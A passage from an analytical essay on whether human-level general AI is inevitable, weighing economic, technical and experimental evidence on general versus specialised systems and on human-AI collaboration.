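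Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a similar argument about cleaning rooms in *The future of AI is already written*. If a human cleaner is given a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, a person still has to be in every room. If a robot can clean a whole room alone, a manufacturer can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so full automation will come "regardless of what choices we make now", which amounts to claiming that AGI, or something close to it, is inevitable. The essay appears on Mechanize's website and ends by recruiting engineers to speed the process up, so Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have an interest in its conclusion.

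Barnett and colleagues infer that the creation of full substitutes for human labour is inevitable because such substitutes will "likely be far more competitive". But if the substitutes are only likely to be more competitive, an argument from competitiveness can show at most that their creation is likely. (Barnett and colleagues also appeal to the history of technology, which needs separate treatment.) Gwern is more careful, allowing that law, unusual circumstances and fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

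The strength of the pressure depends on what the employer wants. In the 100-hour job, AI that does 90% of the work saves 89.1 hours, and removing the person saves only another 9.9. For a trading firm or a research laboratory, which could use almost unlimited output, the increase in speed matters most, so removing the person is worth a great deal. A hospital pharmacy has a fixed number of prescriptions to fill each day. It gets 90% of the possible saving while keeping a pharmacist, who can also take responsibility when something goes wrong.

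Autonomy is also different from generality. The programs that displaced people from advanced chess could only play chess, and a trading algorithm can run without supervision and process nothing but prices. Removing the person creates a need for breadth only where the work is messy. A cleaning robot on its own has to decide whether a scrap of paper on the floor is rubbish or somebody's phone number, which a human cleaner with a vacuum would do without noticing. The argument for agents therefore partly repairs the argument from collaboration, because the machine now needs the understanding that the person used to supply. But it needs only as much as the job requires, so a robot that cleans any room perfectly may still be unable to write a letter.

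*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a different reason to expect agents. It argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want this, and that companies do want it because their customers do. But an AI that pursues goals more persistently can't necessarily handle a wider range of tasks.

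### Many specialised systems instead of one

Perhaps people could get almost everything they want from AI without anyone building a single general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. *LessWrong's AI Services (CAIS)* page defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. An agent with open-ended goals and no deadline would be the opposite. Drexler's model still allows for "flexible, general intelligence" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*), but agents are just one class of product, and progress doesn't depend on them.

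Drexler's proposal is only partly an alternative to AGI, though people sometimes treat it as one. His abstract, in the Oxford archive's copy of *Reframing superintelligence*, allows for "potentially thorough automation of human tasks". If a thousand services together did everything people can do, and another service passed each request to the right one, a customer might not be able to tell the collection from a single general machine. A collection of autonomous services might also meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "systems" in the plural. The proposal gives a good reason to doubt that human-level AI must be one artificial mind with goals of its own, but much less reason to doubt that machines will come to match people across most tasks.

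The model also looks a little dated if it assumes that engineers train a new system from scratch for every task. Developers now usually train one large system on a broad mix of data and adapt it to many uses, because what it learns from one task often helps with others. The resulting services may look separate to customers but share the same underlying system.

Aguirre (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should deliberately choose specialised, controllable systems. He uses "Tool AI" for systems that don't combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Examples include an auction bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow. A system with two of the three properties could still be a tool, though a riskier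 one. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre suggests combining several components that aren't close to AGI into a larger system that is general and capable but that people can monitor and control.

Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" this way. He writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because there are already human ones who could use better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback, and that many workers would still lose their jobs. On whether society could manage such powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". In a 2026 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he again argues for purpose-built tools, backed by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

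Those restrictions would be unnecessary if tools gave every user as much as AGI would. Aguirre expects pressure to build AGI and wants governments to resist it, so his proposal is a plan for creating a defeater. The proposal is compatible with the claim that AGI is inevitable unless stopped, but not with the claim that it is inevitable whatever anyone does. If his composite system performed well enough, it would also count as AGI under definitions that don't require autonomy, such as the one Morris and colleagues prefer.

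LeCun has moved towards specialisation since the 2024 lecture. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, denies that human intelligence is general at all. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a program that is now fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are extremely general, since with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

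Both sides could be right about brains without this affecting whether machines will match them. Most definitions of AGI require a system to be as broad as a person, however narrow that is compared with all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Such a system would satisfy Shane Legg's definition of AGI and go well beyond it. LeCun's change of view is therefore smaller than it looks. He now rejects the word "general" and expects a modular design, but he is still aiming for a machine that can learn whatever people can.

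The paper's case for specialists bears more directly on demand. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem, and argues that a system that divides its capacity among many tasks will usually perform worse than one that concentrates on a single task. An AI built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry, for example, would probably do each job worse than a specialist. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people pay for have much in common, such as ordinary language and the physics of everyday objects. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete. A general system could also do every task worse than a specialist and still match most people at all of them. Customers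 might then choose it because it costs less or because they prefer dealing with one system.

### Tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

Demand for useful machines could also lead to AGI if some valuable task requires general intelligence. Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving the whole problem of AI. The argument is that if customers want a machine to do even one such task, whoever builds that machine will also have built AGI.

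Such judgements have often been wrong. Some of AI's founders expected a machine that played chess well to have captured something central to human thought, but the programs that came to play it well could do nothing else. Researchers often described translation as AI-complete, because choosing the right word can depend on any fact about the world. But travellers were using translation programs long before those programs could hold a conversation. Stefik argued in 2023 that driving is a social activity, in which drivers read one another's intentions, and that automatic drivers couldn't take part in it properly. Driverless taxis with systems built for driving now carry passengers in several cities, although they keep to approved areas and have staff who can help remotely.

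These cases suggest that people are bad at judging which tasks need general intelligence. Moravec's paradox, which LeCun and Goldfeder et al. both cite, is that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard to automate, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy to automate. A narrow system can also meet much of the demand by handling ordinary cases well enough and leaving the rest to people.

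But specialised systems haven't always kept their lead. They made machine translation useful, but large language models, which can also write programs and answer questions about medicine, are now among the best translators. So even after a specialised system can do a task, developers may still benefit from building a more general one that does it better.

### What the world-model theorem proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its surroundings work. This theorem might seem to show that competence at useful tasks brings general understanding with it.

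In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can see which state it is in. A world model is an approximation of those probabilities. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to one place and then another, and the goal's depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

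The proof works by offering the agent choices. Imagine a hospital delivery robot and a stiff door that opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. We give the robot two goals and let it pursue either one:

- at most k of the next 100 pushes open the door
- more than k of them do

The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. When k is small, a competent robot chooses the second goal, and when k is large it chooses the first. If it switches at about k = 70, its choices imply that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can reconstruct a model of the whole environment without looking inside the robot. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

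|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, it is within 0.75 points. Better performance and longer goals both require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only has to get the next step right needs no such model.

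They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the model it produced still got more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. The second extension depends on how the goals are described, because an agent can perform perfectly on goals that concern only its observations without knowing the world behind them. That exception may matter little for a hospital robot, because the hospital needs the medicine to reach the ward, whatever the robot's sensors record.

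The theorem gives the argument from usefulness some support, because the proof only requires the agent to master a small set of simple goals. A company that trained a robot only to be reliable at a few long tasks could therefore produce, as a by-product, a system containing enough information, in principle, to pursue any other goal in the same environment.

However, "general" here means able to pursue many goals "in the same environment", and that environment can be tiny. The agents in the 20-state world came close to being general in this sense, and a robot that knew every corridor of a hospital could be fully general there but unable to read a prescription. The theorem doesn't imply that a system which understands corridors will understand medicine, law or humor.

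The proof also does little to show whether a partner must understand other minds. If we treat a pharmacist as part of the robot's environment, a robot that was reliable over long shared tasks would have to encode how the pharmacist tends to react. But the proof assumes that the probabilities never change, and people learn, get tired and change their minds. An agent could also encode a model without using it, and Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that an agent plans with its model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that people can view even a simple rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

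Most importantly for inevitability, the theorem shows only that an agent that is general in this sense will contain a world model, not how likely anyone is to build one. It also gives a reason for caution, since training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Richens and colleagues call this a limit on strong AI. Where the world is too complicated or unpredictable to model, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't practised.

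### The cost of covering one more task

Whether usefulness leads to human-level generality is partly a question about costs. Imagine that a general system costs $1 billion to develop, plus $1 million to make it reliable at each task, while a specialised system costs $20 million for its one task. For n tasks, the costs in millions of dollars are

- general system: 1,000 + n
- specialised systems: 20n

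The general system is cheaper when 19n is greater than 1,000, which means at least 53 tasks. For 53 tasks, it costs $1,053 million and the specialised systems cost $1,060 million. For 52 tasks, the specialised systems are cheaper by $12 million.

A hospital pharmacy that wanted help with 12 tasks would not pay for a general system on its own, because 12 specialised systems would cost $240 million and a general one would cost $1,012 million. But a developer can also sell to law firms, schools and factories, and together these customers have far more than 53 tasks. A single system also reduces the work of coordination, the last of Klein's ten challenges. With 12 separate assistants, staff might have to tell each one that the children's ward has moved, unless somebody connects the assistants to a shared record.

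These figures are invented, and better technology could raise or lower them. If developers could make a specialised system for $5 million, perhaps by adapting a model someone else had trained, the general system would be cheaper only if it were used for more than 250 tasks.

So the general system may well beat its rivals, but it may not reach human level, because its developer will add another task only if the task is worth more than it costs to add. Suppose that people can do 5,000 distinct tasks and that we rank them by how much customers would pay for a machine to do them. The task ranked k is worth $1 billion divided by k, so the first is worth $1 billion, the second $500 million, and the third $333 million. If each task costs $1 million to add, every task beyond the 1,000th costs more than it is worth.

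By then the system has cost $2 billion and can do tasks worth about $7.5 billion, for a profit of about $5.5 billion. Specialised systems would make about $3.5 billion, because at $20 million each, only the top 50 tasks would be worth covering. The general system is more profitable, but it still does only a fifth of what people can do. Adding the other 4,000 tasks would cost $4 billion and bring in about $1.6 billion, so a profit-seeking developer would leave them out, even though nothing prevents the system from learning them.

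The outcome then depends on the cost of adding a task. If it fell from $1 million to $200,000, the 5,000th task would just pay for itself and the system would cover everything. A machine that could learn a new job from a few instructions and some practice, as people do, might bring the cost far lower. Probably the best argument that usefulness leads to AGI is that people want machines that learn new tasks cheaply, and once such machines exist, hardly any task will be too unimportant to cover. But the cost may not fall evenly. Rare tasks tend to come with less data to learn from, so the least valuable tasks could also be among the most expensive to add.

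The bottleneck calculation also changes the tasks' values. A task worth little by itself may be the last one in a job that still needs a person, so automating it would automate the whole job. Employers might pay far more than $1 million for that, so developers could have good reason to automate some tasks ranked well below the 1,000th. This applies only to tasks in paid work, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires the full range of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities, whether or not anyone would pay for a machine to have them.

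## Experiments on people working with AI

If the argument from collaboration is right, an AI should become a better partner as it learns to understand and do more of what people can. Researchers can test this by giving different people different AI partners and comparing the results. Most have asked the simpler question of whether people do better with AI than without it, but their experiments also give some evidence about what makes AI a good partner.

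### Specialised partners in games

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make and serve as many onion soups as they can. Developers often train game-playing AI by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. This works in a competitive game such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Suppose one move earns the team 8 points if the partner responds perfectly and 1 point otherwise. A program trained only by self-play will treat the move as worth 8 points, but the team will get 1 when a human partner makes a mistake.

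Carroll and colleagues compared an agent trained by self-play with two others. One was trained with a varied population of other programs, and the other with a model of human play, a small neural network that copied people's moves from a few recorded games. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. Across all five kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two (p ≤ 0.01). It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner also did better than two people playing together.

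In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent with the human model could either lead or follow. This required only a rough model of what people do in that kitchen. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so the agents were about as specialised as AI can be.

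*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a later test with 25 people in the same ring-shaped kitchen. Their average score was higher with one specialised agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). With so few players, this is weak evidence that the agent was better than an expert, but it was evidently a competent partner.

Meta's Cicero (2022) had to cooperate through conversation to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move their armies at once. Cicero combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The results don't show how much of its success came from negotiation rather than good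 tactics. Players' alliances in Diplomacy are also temporary, because they are ultimately competing with each other.

Neither system had anything like general intelligence, so working with people doesn't always require it. But a game has fixed rules and a small set of possible moves, and Overcooked players don't have to discover something unexpected like a fishing weight hanging from a stove.

### Whether a pair beats its better member

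In advanced chess, people eventually made their computers' play worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). A negative number means the combination did worse.

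| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
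| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. In one experiment, the result depended on who was stronger. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

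Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI becomes a better partner by communicating more like a human colleague, although people could not question the AI's explanations as they could a colleague's.

These results support the case for removing people more than the case for better partners, at least where the AI is already more accurate than the person. But a program can spot fake hotel reviews by itself and still be as narrow as a chess program.

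The experiments also differ from much present-day work with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. About 85% of the results concerned choices between fixed options. The results varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain why. They also left out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together, where a partner might be most valuable.

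### Language models as teammates

More recent experiments use large language models, which can discuss almost any subject. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The participants spent a day developing ideas for real products in their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing which group had produced them.

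Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (about 10%) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (about 10%). One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the average by about 0.15 standard deviations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

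The assistant seems to have been better at producing ideas than at judging them. Each participant or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while groups with AI did so only about 37% of the time. The AI groups still wrote better proposals because their initial ideas were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have agreed too readily, whereas human colleagues object. If so, a good partner has to be willing to disagree, which is different from knowing about more subjects.

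The experiment lasted one day at one company, Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the researchers' institute at Harvard. Most of the pairs were people who didn't know each other. More importantly for the argument from collaboration, Dell'Acqua and colleagues varied whether people had AI, but not how capable the AI was.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI a more active role. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, write text, and choose or generate pictures. It could do everything in the shared workspace that a person could, except submit an advertisement.

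People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner. A team of two people has twice as many workers, though, so it still made about a third more advertisements in total than one person with AI. The higher output per worker therefore doesn't mean that the AI contributed more than a second person would have. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added.

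The AI teams' text was about 0.3 points better on a seven-point scale, but their pictures were about 0.14 points worse. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads appeared 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or reading time. The click data are hard to reconcile with a difference of more than about 6% in either direction. An AI partner that was weaker than people at part of the job could therefore still do about as well overall as a human partner.

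In human teams, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages tended to produce more advertisements. With an AI partner, that advantage disappeared, and such messages were associated with lower-quality ads. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to send more or fewer of these messages, so the messages may not have caused the difference. But the results suggest that some of the social skills that make a person a good teammate may matter much less in a machine, at least for a 40-minute task.

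### Whose perspective-taking matters

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. People who are good at it tend to make good teammates, which is one reason to expect that a good AI partner would need it too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that theory of mind predicts who works well with AI, but they measured it in the people, not the AI.

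Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and differences between people, they estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it isn't certain that GPT-4o helped people more than Llama did.

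The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when each worked with a person. If this holds for other work, developers could make a model much better at working alone while making it only slightly better at working with a person. But the experiment used closed questions and two models that are now old, so the result may not hold for a long project.

The GPT-4o result also goes against the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, because people and the AI together beat the AI alone even though the AI was better than people. Riedl and Weidmann think conversation explains the difference. They applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations from an AI but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. When people could converse with the AI, they improved even on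 questions it couldn't answer alone. The two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, but it is plausible that AI is a better partner when it can answer follow-up questions.

To measure theory of mind, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but not reliably better when working alone. Each person also tended to get better answers when their messages showed more of these signs than usual. These findings don't prove that considering what the AI knew improved the results, since a clear and complete request may get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking.

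Riedl and Weidmann's results also don't show that an AI partner needs theory of mind. They interpret the results as a sign that people adapt to current models while the models don't adapt much to them. They propose training AI to respond to what its user is thinking, but they didn't test whether that would help. For now, their results fit the objection that the person in a partnership can supply abilities the machine lacks.

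### Memory and breadth

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, compared three ways of managing the memory of the same AI coding agent. They asked 132 people to build two web applications with the agent over four sessions, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars. In one group, the agent saved and updated its memories automatically. In another, people and the agent shared a text file of things to remember. The third group used MemoSync, a system that shows people what the agent has stored and which memories it is using, and lets them correct each memory or limit it to a particular project.

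The MemoSync group built significantly better applications than the other two groups. Its agent's memories also best matched what people wanted it to remember, scoring 88%, compared with 78% for automatic memory and 66% for the text file. The agent had some kind of memory in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory itself helps, but it suggests that people need to be able to see and correct what the agent remembers. In the hospital pharmacy, an assistant that remembers where the children's ward is would be more useful if staff could check the location it had stored.

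None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of breadth. Riedl and Weidmann's two models differed in size, training and skill as well as general knowledge. The agent in Ju and Aral's experiment could discuss subjects unrelated to advertising, but nobody compared it with an agent that could not.

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, when people worked alone without AI, the company's researchers tended to propose technical ideas and its commercial staff commercial ones. This difference disappeared among people working alone with AI. The assistant's knowledge beyond each person's speciality was probably useful, but both specialities belong to the consumer goods business, so an assistant with knowledge of that whole business and nothing else might have done just as well.

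Experiments of this kind are also limited in what they can show about whether human-level general intelligence is inevitable. Random assignment is a good way to find out which abilities help with a given task, because the groups are otherwise alike. But the researcher fixes the task, the price of the AI and the people in the team, and a company can change all of these. Procter & Gamble could halve its teams because one person with AI matched a pair without it, or keep them because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%. The experiment doesn't show which the company will do, and it shows even less about what AI developers will build next.

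### A direct test of the argument

A direct test would vary the breadth of an assistant's knowledge while keeping its skill at the job the same. In the hospital pharmacy, researchers could compare three assistants that are equally good at standard pharmacy tasks when working alone. One would cover only pharmacy, another hospitals in general, and the third everything a general-purpose model covers. Each could have or lack long-term memory, and have or lack a record of what each staff member knows and believes, making 12 versions in all.

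The researchers should also test a set of specialised assistants that together cover as many subjects as the broadest single assistant. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether staff benefit from having one general assistant or just from having help with more subjects. They would also need results for staff alone and for each assistant alone, to find out whether the two working together achieve anything that the better of them couldn't achieve alone.

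Making the narrow assistants would be difficult. If developers remove most subjects from the training data, the assistant may lose ordinary language skills that a pharmacist's helper needs. If they instead block a general model's answers on other subjects, the model can still use its general understanding on pharmacy questions. Both methods are therefore worth trying. If the blocked model were as good a partner as the unrestricted one, but the model trained on fewer subjects were worse, broad understanding would be useful even to a machine that did only one job.

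The tasks also have to require the abilities being tested. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises a series of studies in ASIST, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The AI helpers in those studies were supposed to reason about what people were thinking, but teams could do the tasks without such reasoning, and perhaps do them best that way. The pharmacy experiment would need cases where the assistant can prevent harm only by realising what someone believes, such as when a nurse wrongly thinks a patient has already had a dose.

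Unusual requests are a further problem, because they are where breadth should matter most. Suppose that broad knowledge makes a difference to 2% of requests and raises the success rate on those from 40% to 80%. The overall success rate then rises by only 0.8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

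n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the overall success rate. If p is 70% and d is 0.008, n is about 51,000. A one-day experiment could easily miss the benefit of breadth altogether. If the researchers first collected real requests and then tested only the unusual ones, about 20 for each version would be enough, assuming that the requests are independent of one another. They could multiply the improvement by 2% to estimate its effect on ordinary work.

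If the argument from collaboration is right, results will keep improving from the pharmacy assistant to the hospital assistant to the general one. If the general assistant does no better than the hospital one, its greater breadth isn't making it a better partner in that job, and the researchers would have to try other jobs to see whether pharmacies are unusual. Even if results keep improving, the gain could be too small for anyone to pay for. To find out, the researchers could offer hospitals a choice of assistants at the end of the trial, each priced to reflect its development cost.

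## What companies build and customers buy

We have to look to the market for evidence about which assistants companies will make and which ones hospitals will buy. The leading AI companies mostly train large general models and sell each one in several forms. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an August 2026 report on the company's business customers, ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents use the same underlying models. The main agent is Codex, which writes software and does other work on a computer. Anthropic sells its Claude models through a chat service, agents called Claude Code and Cowork, and an API, which lets other companies' software use a model directly.

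Developers have found general models worth building, but their customers may not be paying for generality. A hospital might buy a general model only because it writes better letters to patients than any other product, and never ask it about law or chess.

### General and specialised systems on the same work

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained its own language model, BloombergGPT, with about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Roughly half of its training text was about finance and half was general, according to *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023). To test whether financial text would make the model better at financial tasks, Bloomberg's researchers compared it with three general models, chosen largely because they were accessible, as *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains. The largest, BLOOM, had 3.5 times as many parameters.

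*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT was far better than the three models it was compared with at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. BLOOM was slightly better at spotting names in a text, but BloombergGPT was much better when the task included working out what each name referred to. On general tests, BloombergGPT did better than models of its own size but worse than BLOOM and Google's PaLM, which was ten times as big.

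So specialising helped a model of a given size. But the financial tests didn't compare BloombergGPT with the strongest general models of the time, which is the comparison a bank choosing what to buy would have wanted most. BloombergGPT was also only partly specialised, since Bloomberg trained it on as much general text as financial text.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, is a clearer success for specialisation. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Its design suits the geometry of proteins, and skill with language can't replace that design. But a general agent can run AlphaFold as a tool, just as a biologist can. A drug company can therefore buy both, and the general agent only has to run AlphaFold when it is needed and use the results correctly.

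Specialised models may also have a place inside agents. An agent sends many requests to a language model during one task, many of them simple, such as putting a date into the right format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that developers should send these simple requests to small models, instead of sending everything to one large general model, as is usual. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for the hardest cases, such as judgements that affect safety. On this view, agents are often limited by their handling of tools and data rather than by a lack of broad knowledge.

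Revenue from general models is a poor guide to how much of the work needs one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and each costs 1 cent with a large general model or a twentieth of a cent with a small model. If the large model handles every request, the task costs $10. If the small model handles 900 of them, the task costs $1.45, and about 69% of that pays for the 100 requests the large model handles.

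General models also keep entering fields that already had specialised programs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave results for a test of turning images of printed string quartets into notation that a computer can edit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.84, up from 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A general model thus quickly got much better at a task that few customers probably asked for, though OpenAI didn't compare Astra with the specialised programs, so the result doesn't show that it beats them.

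### What people use general models for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The leading uses on personal accounts are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. The fastest-growing use is making, analysing or finding images and other media, at 7.8% of messages. People using these accounts for work in early 2026 still mostly created written and visual material, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that more specialised tasks were becoming more common, with health-related documentation among the fastest-growing.

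Anthropic (2026) published a similar analysis in March, based on a sample of a million conversations and API requests. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations in February, down from 24% three months earlier, partly because programmers moved to other Anthropic products and students were on holiday. Across all its reports, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. That figure hardly rose between the last two reports, so people were mostly spreading their use more evenly across familiar tasks rather than bringing new ones.

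Among businesses that use the API, by contrast, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. Anthropic's June report (2026) sorted conversations in the company's chat service and Cowork into more than 30 categories by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

These figures show that customers as a group want help with many things, but not that any one customer does. If 1,000 companies each used Claude for three tasks, and no two companies chose the same task, Anthropic would see 3,000 different tasks. Anthropic could still profit from a general model by spreading its cost over all of them, but the argument from collaboration is that people want one partner for many kinds of work. To test that, researchers would need to count how many kinds of work each person uses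 Claude for.

Customers don't always choose the most capable model. In February 2026, people with paid Claude.ai accounts used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. For every extra $10 an hour that American workers earn for a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API. People seem to pay for extra ability when the work is valuable and use less capable models for other tasks.

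### How much work people hand over

Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if a person gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the two develop the work together or the person wants to learn something or have something checked. Augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the news site PPC Land. The categories are rough. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automation, although most people would call that working together.

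Businesses using Anthropic's API delegate more to AI than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business API use was automation, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai use. The API share had fallen sharply by the following February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so businesses may be no less willing to delegate.

OpenAI instead sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". In its *Signals individual data* (2026), asking means seeking information, doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and expressing means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. In an earlier study, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Among messages about work, 56%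 were doing. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that doing was more than twice as common at work as outside it. These figures overstate how much people delegate, because a request for a first draft counts as doing even if the person then rewrites every line.

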